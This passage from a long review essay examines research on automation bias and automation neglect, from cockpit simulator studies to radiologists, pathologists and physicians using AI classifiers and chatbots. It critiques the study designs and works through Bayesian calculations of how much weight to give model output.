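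Students made more errors if they believed the aid made them more accurate (correlations of 0.44 with omission errors and 0.59 with commission errors). They also made more errors if they felt it let them off-load responsibility (0.44 and 0.66). These results suggest that the students who relied most on the aid made the most errors. Skitka called the overall picture "somewhat contradictory", but the correlations are consistent when read correctly.

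The direction of cause is uncertain because students filled in the questionnaire after the task. A student who watched the gauges would have caught more of the aid's mistakes, so a low opinion of the aid could be a result of checking as well as a reason for it. Jovchevski and colleagues also report that in later work Skitka's team found only a weak link between commission errors and a belief that computers make better decisions. The link had been strong in an earlier study where all the information was easy to access. Skitka's team inferred that when checking takes work, beliefs about computers matter less, and attention and effort matter more.

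### Failing to look, or looking and discounting

A student who followed a wrong directive may not have looked at the gauge, or she may have seen it and trusted the computer more. Skitka tried to distinguish these explanations with three written scenarios that gave participants the computer's output, the gauge readings and how often each was right. If participants still favored the computer, they would be discounting the gauges; otherwise, the errors in the simulator were more likely to come from a failure to look.

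In the first scenario, 70 students imagined flying a plane that had just shaken with a loud bang. The computer reported a fire in engine 1, while the gauges showed that engine 2 was failing. The students made 18 choices about which engine to shut down. Across these choices, the computer and the gauges were each right 50%, 80% or 90% of the time (Skitka gives the top figure as 99% in some places), and an airport was either near or far. Following the computer scored +1 and following the gauges scored −1.

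The average score was 0.01, almost exactly neutral. When one source was more reliable, the great majority of students followed it, and when both were equally reliable, students as a group had no significant preference. Individual scores clustered around −0.33 and +0.33, which are exactly the scores of someone who always follows the more reliable source and picks the same source in all six ties. Skitka interpreted the clusters as a sign that some people prefer gauges and others prefer computers, but a preference that only settles ties does not reduce accuracy.

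The other two scenarios concerned a car that might have lost its oil pressure and a nuclear reactor that might be overheating. The reactor scenario used only the 80% and 90% reliabilities. Average scores were again close to zero (−0.01 and 0.04). In the simulator experiments, the aid always told students to do something, while the gauges often implied that nothing was needed, so students might have followed the aid out of a preference for action. To test this, the new scenarios had the computer call for action for half of the participants and the gauges for the other half. In the reactor scenario, participants followed whichever source called for a shutdown nearly 70% of the time. In the car scenario, they preferred to stop the car if they were in a safe neighborhood, but not if they were in a dangerous one.

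Skitka considered it less rational to act when the less reliable source recommended it, but this may be the right decision if a needless stop does little harm. Suppose trouble and no trouble are equally likely beforehand, the computer is right 80% of the time and reports trouble, and the gauges are right 90% of the time and show none. The computer's warning multiplies the odds of trouble by 4 and the gauges divide them by 9, which leaves a 31% chance of trouble if their errors are independent. A driver should then stop if a needless stop is less than about four-ninths as bad as driving on with a failing engine, which is probably the case in a safe neighborhood.

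Skitka concluded that commission errors come from a "short-circuited" analysis, in which people act before they consult other sources. The scenarios show that people can weigh a computer against a gauge sensibly when they have plenty of time and are given exact reliabilities, but not what people do when they come across a contradictory reading in the middle of a busy task.

### Where attention goes

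Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey proposed in 2010 that complacency and automation bias have a common source in attention. When an aid usually works, its user has little reason to keep checking the underlying information, so she shifts her attention elsewhere. Nothing bad usually happens, and the habit grows stronger. When the aid fails, she does not take in the information that would reveal the failure. She then makes an omission error if the aid was silent, or a commission error if it gave bad advice. If she notices a failure, she trusts the aid less and returns her attention to the underlying information.

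Parasuraman and Manzey attributed this shift to overtrust but said it could be conscious or unconscious. A student could therefore tell the researchers that the aid was right 81% of the time and still, without deciding to, act as if it were never wrong. They also expected people to rely on an aid more when it recommends a specific action than when it only helps them analyze the situation. Sarter and Schroeder (2001) had found this with pilots who faced ice on the wings or tail. Wrong information made the pilots' decisions worse, especially when the aid also told them what to do about the ice.

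Parasuraman and Manzey acknowledged having little evidence on what happens when people do look at the contradictory information. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) provided some. The researchers trained 56 engineering students to supervise the life-support system of a simulated space capsule. Readings stayed hidden until a student clicked on them, which let the researchers record what each student checked. Three groups of 14 used aids that diagnosed faults, and a fourth group of 14 worked without one. The researchers warned the aided students to check the diagnoses. Each aid then gave 18 correct diagnoses in a row, followed by a wrong one.

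Of the 42 aided students, 18 accepted the wrong diagnosis, while only one of the 14 unaided students misdiagnosed the same fault. The aids differed in how much of the repair they took over, but the error rate did not differ significantly between them. With only 14 students in each group, however, only a very large difference could have been detected.

Seven of the 18 students had skipped at least one of the readings they needed to see that the aid was wrong, as Skitka's explanation predicts. The other 11 had opened them all but spent no longer on each than they did when the aid was right, whereas students who caught the mistake slowed down. Somebody who notices a conflict and then decides to trust the aid would probably need extra time as well. Manzey and colleagues therefore compare the error to "looking but not seeing", in which a person has the information in front of her without taking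 it in. After a second experiment, they concluded that commission errors can arise because people check too little, read contradictory information inattentively, or understand it and discount it. Requiring people to open every relevant screen would prevent only the first of these.

The second experiment also supported the idea that attention responds to experience, since a failure of the aid affected people more than a period of reliable operation did. This is a problem for very reliable aids, because their users experience few failures before one that matters.

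### When deferring to the aid is reasonable

Nobody can check everything, and it is usually right to follow an aid that is correct 94% of the time. Jovchevski and colleagues try to define when following it becomes a bias, and they distinguish two forms. In *weak* automation bias, the user follows the aid without consulting accessible evidence against its advice, which they regard as a kind of negligence. In *strong* automation bias, the user pays attention to that evidence but follows the aid anyway.

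Evidence counts as accessible only if a person with the right training could reasonably have recognized the contradiction. On this view, an operator who makes mistakes because of an impossible workload is not biased. This distinction matters for assigning blame after accidents. In the 2003 Iraq War, US Patriot missile crews fired on a British and an American aircraft that the system had classified as threats, killing three aircrew. Jovchevski and colleagues cite the case as automation bias because the crews had seen that the system was unreliable. But by their own criterion, whether the crews showed automation bias also depends on how much time they had to verify a target.

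A skeptic can object, much as Collins did about anchoring, that strong automation bias is sensible deference by people who are unsure of their own judgement. On this view, only people who follow the aid while confident that it is wrong are biased, and there may be hardly any of them.

Jovchevski and colleagues reply that trust is excessive when it exceeds what a system's actual capabilities warrant, regardless of confidence. They would judge this by whether relying on the system led to right or wrong decisions. Their example is a study by Rosbach and colleagues in which 28 pathology experts estimated the share of tumor cells in tissue samples, with and without AI. In 67 cases, the experts adopted AI advice that contradicted their own assessment. Their estimates improved in 29 of these cases and worsened in 38, and Jovchevski and colleagues count the 38 as strong automation bias.

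But this judges reliance by its outcome, which Fok and Weld criticized. The experts may have had no way to tell the 29 good recommendations from the 38 bad ones. Chance alone could also easily produce a split of 38 to 29, so it isn't even enough to establish that the advice did more harm than good.

Their second reply is more persuasive. They imagine a loan officer who thinks an applicant with an irregular income is probably creditworthy, though he isn't confident. An AI system labels her high-risk. The officer knows that the system's training data contained too few gig workers, but he defers to it because it has usually been right. His mistake is relying on the system's general record when he has specific information that it is less reliable for people like this applicant. Under Bayes' rule, he should give the label a likelihood ratio closer to 1.

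In an experiment by Klingbeil and colleagues (2024), participants decided whether to cooperate with another player after studying that player's past choices. Among participants who thought the other player very unlikely to cooperate, 6% cooperated without advice, compared with 44% when advice labeled as coming from an AI encouraged them to. Advice labeled as coming from an expert had no significant effect. People do sometimes follow AI advice against their own firm judgement, but whether that was irrational here depends on how accurate they had reason to think the AI was.

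The skeptic's objection applies less to the first cockpit experiment, because the students knew that the gauges were always right and that the aid could be wrong. A student who read a gauge correctly had no reason to defer to the aid, however unsure of herself she felt. She could justify deferring only if checking took too much effort, but aided students gained nothing measurable from checking less.

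Jovchevski and colleagues accept that deference can be rational, particularly when a system performs much better than people on tasks they can't verify. They also object to strong automation bias on moral grounds, arguing that it compromises a person's autonomy and her duty to exercise judgement when the stakes are high. That could be a reason to object to deference even where it improves accuracy, but it isn't a claim about misreading evidence.

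People may also defer for reasons unrelated to trust. Jovchevski and colleagues mention a survey in which many Canadian judges and lawyers did not consider risk-assessment tools particularly reliable but preferred to use them because this reduced their professional risk. Similarly, a pilot or physician who expects to be blamed for overriding a system might follow it while believing it is wrong. An experimenter who recorded only the decision would count this as automation bias.

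## Automation bias with machine-learning classifiers and chatbots

Radiologists and physicians check a machine-learning model's output against an image or a patient history, which is rarely as dependable as the gauges in the first cockpit experiment. They might misread the image or history, and the model is sometimes more accurate than they are. Experiments can show fairly easily that wrong output makes people's decisions worse. To show that people defer too much, researchers also need to know how the same people would have done without the model and how much reason they had to trust it.

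### Mammograms that the AI got wrong

*Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, *Radiology*, July 2026) describes a study of 10 breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service, who had a median of 14 years' experience. They judged 60 mammograms without AI. Six weeks later they judged the same mammograms with a commercial product that marks suspicious areas and scores each from 0 to 100. The product displayed every mark that scored 10 or more.

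The researchers deliberately included many cases that the AI got wrong. It missed 14 of the 40 cancers and put false marks on 14 of the 20 healthy cases. On the cancers it missed, the readers' median sensitivity was 71% without AI (10 of the 14 cancers) and 39% with it (five or six). The additional misses with AI are omission errors in Skitka's sense. We know the readers could have found more of these cancers because they also judged the same images unaided.

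False marks had the opposite effect from what automation bias would predict. A typical reader correctly cleared three of the 14 healthy cases when working alone, and five or six when the AI had marked something on them. A low score next to a spot that had worried readers may have reassured them. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a healthy mammogram on which the AI placed three marks, two scored at 35% and one at 10%. Six of the 10 readers reported something suspicious on it when working alone, but only two did with the AI.

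Both results would also appear if the readers had become less willing to recall anyone in the second round, because they would then miss more cancers and raise fewer false alarms. Everyone worked without AI first, so the study can't separate the effect of the AI from the effect of a second reading. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, another reader study, found a similar combination, with AI lowering sensitivity by 7%, raising specificity by 28% and cutting reading time by 38%.

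The readers' eye movements are some evidence that they searched less. On cancers the AI had missed, they made 0.44 fixations per second with the AI and 0.47 without it. Hall (2026), in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*, quotes the researchers as saying that correct suggestions did not change fixation behavior. But a 6% drop in fixations seems too small to explain why readers missed nearly half of the cancers they had found before. Some may have looked at the tumor and dismissed it, just as Manzey's students dismissed readings they had looked at.

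It is harder to say how much the readers should have trusted the AI. In this test set it marked 65% of cancers correctly and put false marks on 70% of healthy cases, so its output was practically worthless, and a reader who knew this would have ignored it. But readers who expected the accuracy of a commercial product in ordinary use had reason to treat a missing mark as evidence against cancer. For example, if an AI marks 90% of cancers and leaves half of healthy women unmarked, a missing mark cuts the odds of cancer to a fifth of what they were.

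The damage in ordinary screening depends on how many cancers the AI misses. Suppose it misses 10 out of every 100, and readers' sensitivity on those 10 falls by 32 points. Readers then miss about three more cancers, but they make up for these if the AI raises their sensitivity on the other 90 by at least 3.6 points. This may well happen, since radiologists in *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025) detected breast cancer more accurately with AI support. They also spent more time looking at suspicious areas and less on the rest of the breast.

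### Ten right answers, then planted errors

The best-known earlier experiment, by Dratsch and colleagues in 2023, found much larger drops in accuracy. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, reports that the experiment had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks. With each mammogram, they saw a suggested rating that they believed came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were correct, but the researchers made 12 of the next 40 wrong.

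| Readers | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

These figures compare accuracy with right suggestions to accuracy with wrong ones, so they combine the help from the former with the harm from the latter. If the inexperienced readers would have rated 50% of the mammograms correctly on their own, right suggestions raised their accuracy by 30 points and wrong ones lowered it by 30. The 60-point drop therefore overstates the harm from wrong suggestions, unless right suggestions gave no help.

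The readers also had good reason to trust the product at first. Someone who knows nothing about an AI's accuracy, considers every level from 0% to 100% equally likely and then sees 10 correct suggestions out of 10 should put the chance that the next one is right at 11 in 12, or 92%. The AI's accuracy after that was 70%. An inexperienced reader who could not recognize the errors would have followed most of them even if she had weighed the evidence perfectly.

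### Pathologists under time pressure

When pathologists test a tumor's DNA, they need to know what share of the cells in the sample are cancerous, which is hard to judge by eye. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, 28 experts estimated this share for 20 tissue images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI's estimate. They had 10 seconds per image for half of the images. The researchers counted an estimate as right if it fell on the correct side of 25%, the minimum for one kind of DNA test.

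In 38 of the 560 assessments with AI (7%), an expert abandoned a right answer for the AI's wrong one, which Jovchevski and colleagues call strong automation bias. Even this figure may be too high, because no group repeated the task without AI. An expert who estimates 27% one day could easily say 24% two weeks later, and if the AI happened to be wrong on that image, the researchers would count the change as automation bias.

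The AI made the experts more accurate overall. Their average error fell from 13.6 percentage points to 11.7 with unlimited time, and from 15.3 to 12.2 with the time limit. Harmful reversals were equally common in both conditions (19 of 280 assessments in each). The average error in these cases was 27.8 points with the time limit and 19.4 without it, which the researchers interpret as more severe automation bias under time pressure. However, with only 19 cases in each condition and errors that varied widely, chance could easily produce such a difference.

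Experts did move further toward the AI's estimate when they were hurried. On a scale from 0 (ignoring the AI) to 1 (adopting its estimate), their average rose from 0.48 to 0.54. But time pressure also made their own estimates worse, so under Bayes' rule they should rely more on the AI. A rough calculation of how much more assumes that the AI is as accurate as an expert with unlimited time and that their errors are independent. The best weight on the AI's estimate is then 0.50 for an unhurried expert and 0.56 for a hurried one. This increase is as large as the experts' actual increase, which is therefore not evidence that hurry made them less rational.

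### A chatbot with planted errors

Chatbots give physicians a written argument for a diagnosis, which may make an error harder to spot than a false mark on an image. Qazi and colleagues, in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, tested the effect of chatbot errors on 44 physicians in Pakistan in 2025. All of the physicians had taken a 20-hour course on using AI. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six fictitious patients and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half of them received the chatbot's unmodified recommendations, and the other half received recommendations in which the researchers had planted errors for three of the six patients.

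The physicians who received unmodified advice averaged 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those who received flawed advice averaged 73.3%. The difference is 11.6 points, but the researchers report a gap of 14.0 points because they adjusted for other differences between the groups. Adjustment widens the gap when the lower-scoring group had some other advantage, such as more experience, that hid part of the harm from flawed advice. The adjusted estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 8.3 to 19.7 points, and the raw difference lies well within that interval.

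Both figures understate the effect on the cases that contained errors, because the scores are averages over all six cases. If the groups did equally well on the three unaltered cases, the raw gap on the other three was about 23 points. The gap was probably larger among physicians who read the flawed advice, since NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT.

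The scoring also affects the size of the gap. *Trust or Verify?* (2025), a plan that the Lahore University of Management Sciences team registered before the trial, gave 2 points for the most accurate final diagnosis. The trial's other registration, *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, gave 18 points for it and 1 point for each correct supporting or opposing finding. Under the second scheme, a physician who reasoned carefully but chose the wrong diagnosis would lose much of her score, so the measure of diagnostic reasoning depends heavily on the final diagnosis, for which the group averages were 90.5% and 76.1%.

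As in the experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, nobody worked without AI. If unaided physicians would have scored 75%, the flawed advice did almost no harm on average, and the gap mostly reflects how much the unmodified advice helped. If they would have scored 85%, the flawed advice caused the entire gap. A later trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, used a similar design to test a way of preventing such errors.

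### Whether it matters that the advice comes from a machine

Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu object that wrong information from any source would have this effect. A physician who gets wrong advice from a colleague may also reach a wrong diagnosis, and that would not be automation bias. To show that people defer to machines in particular, an experiment has to give some participants the same wrong advice from a human.

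In an earlier study with chest X-rays, *Do as AI say*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021) recruited 138 radiologists and 127 physicians from internal and emergency medicine. Each participant judged eight cases and received advice that was right on six and wrong on two. Human experts had written all the advice, but half of the participants read that it came from an AI system and the other half from an experienced radiologist.

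Radiologists were 40 percentage points more accurate with correct advice than with wrong advice, and the other physicians were 38 points more accurate. Labelling the advice as coming from an AI made no significant difference to accuracy in either group. Radiologists rated the advice lower in quality when they thought it came from an AI, but they followed it just as often. Asking physicians whether they trust AI may therefore reveal little about how they will use it.

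These results support the objection, at least for short written advice on X-rays. But the label can matter elsewhere. In the cooperation experiment by Klingbeil and colleagues, people changed their decisions when advice was labeled as coming from an AI but not when it was labeled as coming from an expert. Even if the objection is correct, a patient is still harmed when AI advice leads her physician to the wrong diagnosis, whether or not a colleague's advice would have done the same.

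Gaube and colleagues also conclude that physicians differ widely in how easily bad advice misleads them, but most of the apparent differences between radiologists could be luck. They call 28% of the radiologists and 42% of the other physicians "susceptible" because they always gave a wrong diagnosis after wrong advice, though each physician received wrong advice on only two cases. The radiologists were wrong on about half of these cases. If each radiologist had the same 50% chance of error on each case, about 25% would be wrong both times and about 25% would be right both times. The actual shares were both 28%.

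### Checking figures in company reports

Office workers increasingly check information that an AI has extracted from documents. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) studied this task with 2,784 online workers. For each of 10 tables of greenhouse-gas emissions from company reports, the workers judged whether a figure supposedly extracted by an AI was correct. The researchers had written the figures themselves. They scored only the last seven tables, for which four figures were wrong and three were right.

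Some workers only had to say that a figure was wrong, while others also had to type in the correct one. The extra work made people accept more wrong suggestions. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of research on AI risks, cites this result as an example of how mental shortcuts lead to automation bias. However, workers who had to type a correction also rejected fewer right suggestions, and their overall accuracy was slightly higher (68% compared with 66%). Accuracy did not differ between the groups in a statistical model that included the workers' age, attitudes and other characteristics. The extra work made people less willing to reject suggestions, whether right or wrong, but no worse at telling right figures from wrong ones.

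Workers' attitudes toward AI mattered more. About 1,200 of them had answered a survey on the subject a week earlier, and those with less favorable views accepted fewer wrong suggestions and were more accurate. Skepticism improves accuracy when most suggestions are wrong, as they were in the scored tables. If a skeptic rejects one percentage point more of both the wrong and the right suggestions, her accuracy rises slightly when four out of seven are wrong, but with an AI that is right 95% of the time, she would create 19 errors for each one she caught.

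The errors workers missed suggest that lack of knowledge was a bigger problem than deference to the AI. Workers caught 82% of misspelled figures and about 77% of figures from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of those that broke the definitions in the instructions. On one table, the AI's suggestion was right, but workers needed specialized knowledge to see why, and only 21% accepted it. If they had deferred to the AI whenever they lacked the knowledge to judge its suggestion, nearly all of them would have got that table right.

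### Studies that found little or no automation bias

Some people use a model's output very well. In *An Empirical Investigation of Reliance on AI-Assistance in a Noisy-Image Classification Task*, Tejeda Lemus, Kumar and Steyvers asked 132 people to identify everyday objects, such as cats and bicycles, in distorted images. Each person worked with one of three AI classifiers, one less accurate than people, one about as accurate, and one more accurate. For 192 of the 256 images, participants saw the AI's answer and confidence from the start. They learned the correct answer after every image.

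People did better with any of the three classifiers than they did alone, even the one that was less accurate than they were. The researchers tested for automation bias by comparing people's accuracy with that of someone who always accepts the AI's answer. This test can miss over-reliance, because a person can rely on an AI too much without always following it. The researchers also made a more convincing comparison, calculating how often at least one of the two, person or AI, would identify each image correctly. Participants working with the AI came close to that figure, so over-reliance can't have lowered their accuracy much.

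Tejeda Lemus and colleagues suggest three reasons: people are experts at recognizing everyday objects and know when they are unsure, participants had to state their confidence in each answer, and they received constant feedback on the AI. By contrast, a radiologist who reads a screening mammogram may wait years to learn whether she missed a cancer.

*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomized trial with real patients in which researchers looked for signs that physicians were copying a chatbot's assessments into their clinical notes. The researchers did little better than chance at telling from the notes alone which physicians had received the chatbot's help. They also found no significant differences in diagnoses, tests or treatment plans. These results are good evidence against wholesale copying but weaker evidence against automation bias. Physicians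 who followed the chatbot's mistakes on a few patients would hardly change the notes as a whole, and if the chatbot usually agreed with physicians, their notes would look the same whether or not they relied on it.

### Whether the experiments provoke the bias

Participants in these studies often make dozens of similar decisions in a row, which might bore them into accepting whatever the AI suggests. In *Is Overreliance on AI Provoked by Study Design?*, Zhang, Tong and colleagues investigated this by asking 47 people to read 50 short biographies and guess each person's occupation, with an AI's prediction shown above each biography. Each block of five biographies contained exactly one wrong prediction, so the researchers could track over-reliance as the task went on.

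Among people who did all 50 biographies in one sitting, the trend line for accepting the AI's wrong predictions rose from about 47% in the first block to 60% in the last. They also spent less time on each biography as the experiment went on. Boredom could explain both changes, but participants might also have learned that the AI was usually right, which would be a good reason to check it less.

To distinguish between these explanations, the researchers had some people complete the blocks in 10 short sessions at least an hour apart. If boredom were the cause, over-reliance should have been lower in this group, but on average it was slightly higher. The comparison is weak evidence, because participants found the repeated sessions annoying and the groups were small.

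High error rates can also make experiments unrepresentative. The AI was wrong on 28 of the 60 mammograms in the study by Taib and colleagues, and the flawed advice in the chatbot trial contained errors in half of the cases. Researchers need many errors to measure how people respond to them, but participants who have learned to trust more accurate systems will seem far too trusting in these experiments.

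### What the percentages count

The rates in these studies differ partly because researchers divide by different totals. In a mammography study by Pesapane and colleagues, six radiologists saw wrong AI recommendations on cases that the researchers had manipulated. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* reports that the radiologists followed the AI in 65 of 180 such readings (36%) when its recommendation came first. The pathologists' rate of 7% is much lower, but its denominator also includes all the assessments in which the AI was right and following it could not have caused an error.

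| Study | What the researchers counted | Out of | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Stuck on Suggestions* | Right answers abandoned for the AI's wrong one | All assessments with AI | 7% |
| AuntMinnieEurope, on Pesapane and colleagues | Wrong recommendations followed | All readings with a wrong recommendation shown first | 36% |
| Gaube and colleagues | Radiologists who were wrong both times | All radiologists | 28% |
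| Beck and colleagues | Misspelled figures accepted | All misspelled figures | 18% |
| Beck and colleagues | Figures accepted although they broke the definitions | All such figures | 69% |

The pathologists could look much like the radiologists if their rate were calculated with a different denominator. Suppose the AI's estimate was on the wrong side of 25% for five of the 20 tissue images, and the pathologists had been right on 80% of those when they worked alone. They would then have had 112 chances to abandon a right answer for a wrong one, and the 38 times they did so would be 34% of those chances.

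Rates also depend on whether researchers know what people would have answered alone. Counting only people who switch from a right answer excludes mistakes that people would have made anyway, but it also excludes omission errors that occur because a person never searches properly. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), which compared cadets at the US Military Academy with members of the public, counted only switches. It found that both groups rejected correct advice more often than they followed incorrect advice, but this result does not cover problems that people miss when an AI fails to flag them.

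### What makes people more or less likely to follow wrong output

Experience usually reduces automation bias. In the study by Dratsch and colleagues, very experienced radiologists resisted wrong suggestions better than others did. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms* reports a similar pattern in a small study, in which nine readers judged 20 brain scans with and without AI. When the AI falsely marked an aneurysm, the share of readings that called the scan unremarkable fell from 63% to 23% among inexperienced readers and from 60% to 47% among moderately experienced readers, but stayed at 63% among very experienced readers. The pathologists with more years of practice also moved less toward the AI's estimates.

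Experts could show this pattern without being less biased. Suppose an AI is right 90% of the time, its errors are independent of the reader's, and both answers are equally likely beforehand. A reader who is right 80% of the time should defer to the AI when they disagree, but one who is right 95% of the time should not. Both are reasoning correctly, but the first will follow many more of the AI's errors. Experience also doesn't guarantee that readers will catch these errors. The readers in the study by Taib and colleagues had a median of 14 years of experience and still missed many more cancers with the AI. However, most of them had little experience with AI, which is a different skill.

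When an AI is rarely wrong, a large drop in readers' accuracy on its errors can have a small effect on their overall accuracy. In the experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, 30% of the AI's later suggestions were wrong. At that rate, inexperienced readers would rate about 62% of mammograms correctly and very experienced readers about 71%. If they responded in the same way to an AI that was wrong only 5% of the time, the figures would be 77% and 80%.

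People may also change how much they rely on an AI as they learn how often it errs, but they have to notice the errors first. The people who identified distorted images saw the right answer every time, and they adapted well to classifiers of very different quality. The online workers who checked emissions figures had to find the errors themselves, and whether their first three suggestions were all right or all wrong made no meaningful difference to how they treated the rest.

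The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that automation bias seems to vary with the interface and with how accountable people are. Dratsch recommends making users feel accountable for their own decisions, according to RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Accuracy*. The evidence that this works is limited. Mosier and colleagues tried to make pilots feel more accountable, but this did not reduce the pilots' errors. In the study by Beck and colleagues, a bonus for the most accurate 10% of workers had no meaningful effect, though it was only 75 pence. A bonus of any size also can't help people check a figure more accurately if they don't know the rules for it.

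## Giving the model too little weight and counting the same evidence twice

*Automation neglect* is giving a model's output too little weight relative to one's own judgement, so people adjust their estimates too little toward the model's. *Correlation neglect* is treating two pieces of evidence as independent when they share information, which usually makes people adjust too far. These errors can partly cancel out, so a person's final estimate may be about right even if she makes both.

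### Algorithm aversion and algorithm appreciation

People can make either error without disliking machines. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey described such a dislike in 2015 and called it *algorithm aversion*. In their experiments, people became less willing to bet on a statistical model after watching it make forecasts, some of them wrong, even if they had also watched it beat a human forecaster. Algorithm aversion is a preference about whether to rely on a model or a person. Automation neglect concerns how far someone moves their estimate toward a model's output, and a physician who thinks highly of a model can still move too little.

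Logg, Minson and Moore reported the opposite preference in 2019 and called it *algorithm appreciation*. People moved their estimates further toward advice when they believed it came from an algorithm rather than a person. The preference weakened when the alternative to the algorithm was people's own judgement, and experienced forecasters gave the algorithm less weight than laypeople did.

People can show both algorithm appreciation and automation neglect, because appreciation means giving an algorithm more weight than a human adviser, while neglect means giving it less weight than its advice deserves. For example, if people give a human's advice 40% of the weight it deserves and an algorithm's equally good advice 50%, they favor the algorithm but still underweight it.

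### Radiologists with a model better than most of them

The most detailed evidence of automation neglect comes from Agarwal and colleagues. They recruited 227 professional radiologists, most of them through companies that read scans remotely for US healthcare providers. The radiologists judged X-rays of past patients under four conditions: the image alone, with the patient's clinical history, with a model's probabilities, and with both. They gave a probability for each possible finding and said whether they would recommend treatment or follow-up. The main results concern cloudy areas in the lungs and abnormalities of the heart and central chest.

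The model was trained on about 224,000 chest X-rays and used no clinical history. Before they started, the radiologists received figures on its performance, looked at 50 example X-rays with its output and answered comprehension questions. In a survey at the end, only 16% thought the model was inaccurate.

In a random pair of X-rays, one with a finding and one without, the model gave the higher probability to the one with the finding 85% of the time. This made it more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. An ideal combination of its output with a radiologist's own estimate would have reached 88%.

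The radiologists gained none of this on average. When they could see the model's probabilities, their estimates were 18% closer to those probabilities but no closer to the correct answers. Clinical history, which the model lacked, reduced their average error by 4%.

The average hid both gains and losses. Seeing the model's probability made the radiologists more accurate when it was below 20%, but made both their estimates and their decisions worse when it was in the middle range.

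The model also seemed to help radiologists who had been unsure and to harm those who had been confident that a finding was absent. This evidence is weaker because the researchers grouped cases by the estimates radiologists gave without the model. An estimate close to zero has little room to fall on another reading, so ordinary noise could produce some of the apparent harm. Grouping cases by the model's output, which is fixed, avoids this problem.

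### Why a low weight alone does no harm

Seeing a model's output can't make a perfectly rational radiologist do worse on average, since she could always ignore it. The harm at middling probabilities therefore points to some error in how radiologists used the model. Agarwal and colleagues show that automation neglect can't be the only error.

Suppose a physician gives her own findings their full weight (*d* = 1 in the weighted form of Bayes' rule) but gives the model too little (*b* between 0 and 1). Her final probability then lies between her starting point and the Bayesian benchmark. If the model's output moves her past the threshold for a different decision, the benchmark is past that threshold too, so a perfect reasoner would also have changed the decision. Underweighting the model only makes her miss changes she should have made. For example, if a flag with a likelihood ratio of 4 should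 take her from 30% to 63% but she stops at 46%, she still says "no pneumonia", as she would have without the model.

A reader who gives the model too much weight has no such protection. If she starts at 10%, the same flag should raise her estimate to 31%, but with *b* = 1.8 she reaches 57% and wrongly switches to "pneumonia".

Correlation neglect can do the same damage. In the earlier example, the physician's estimate of 30% already reflects a shadow that the model also reacts to. The flag's new evidence has a likelihood ratio of only 1.5, which should raise her estimate to 39%, but she multiplies her odds by the flag's full likelihood ratio of 4 and ends at 63%.

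Of 100 such patients, 30 have pneumonia. Without the model, the physician says "no pneumonia" every time and is right about 70 of them. The model flags 90% of the ill patients (27) and 60% of the healthy ones (42). If she counts the shadow twice, she says "pneumonia" for all 69 flagged patients and is right about 27. She is also right about the 28 healthy patients without a flag, for a total of 55. That is 15 fewer correct diagnoses than she made without the model, even though the flag is informative. If she had allowed for the overlap, she would have put the probability of pneumonia below 50% for every patient and still been right about 70.

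Overlap can even turn evidence for disease into evidence against it. Suppose a disease has a base rate of 10% and the model gives a patient 30%. On its own, that output is evidence for disease, with a likelihood ratio of about 3.9. But the radiologist has already seen a dense shadow on the X-ray and thinks the probability is 60%. The model usually gives X-rays like this one a much higher figure. Suppose that, among patients with such a shadow, an output of 30% is three times as common in the healthy as in the ill. The radiologist should then lower her estimate to 33%, but if she ignores the overlap, she will raise it to 85%. Giving the model less weight would make this error smaller, but she would still raise her estimate when she should lower it.

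### What the estimated weights mean

Agarwal and colleagues estimated how radiologists weighed the model by using cases that the same radiologist had read both with and without it. They treated the reading without the model as the radiologist's prior. They then used a machine-learning algorithm to estimate the correct probability from that reading and the model's output.

In the description that best fitted the data, radiologists treated the model's output as independent of their own reading (correlation neglect) and gave it a weight of *b* = 0.26, compared with *d* = 0.88 for their own information (automation neglect).

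The 0.26 is a weight on the output's full likelihood ratio, including the part the physicians already knew, so it doesn't mean they used only a quarter of the new information in the output. In the example with the shadow, a physician with these weights would end at 40%, close to the right answer of 39%, because her two errors nearly cancel. If the whole flag were new evidence, she would still end at 40%, but the right answer would be 63%. When the researchers measured the weight on new information alone, they got 0.53, although that description fitted the data much less well.

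The pattern of gains and losses supports the finding of correlation neglect. In about 25% of cases, a radiologist who ignored the overlap would adjust her estimate in the right direction and not too far, and the model reduced the average error in these cases by 9.5 percentage points. In another 52%, she would adjust in the right direction but possibly too far, and the error rose by 3.2 points. In the remaining 22.5%, she would adjust in the wrong direction, and the error rose by 4.2 points. Weighted by how common the cases are, these effects nearly cancel out, which matches the overall result.

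Radiologists lowered their estimates when the model was confident that a finding was absent. This doesn't fit another explanation that Agarwal and colleagues considered, that fear of missing a disease made radiologists willing to raise their estimates but not to lower them.

Whether the radiologists reasoned badly is less clear. The researchers leave open whether the radiologists misapplied Bayes' rule or applied it correctly to a mistaken idea of the model. To work out how much an output added to her own reading, a radiologist would have needed to know how often the model gives that output for ill patients and for healthy patients whose X-rays look the same to her. The researchers estimated this from thousands of paired readings, while the radiologists had only general performance figures and 50 examples. The radiologists could hardly have calculated the right answer from these, so the weights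 are more useful as a description of their errors than as an explanation.

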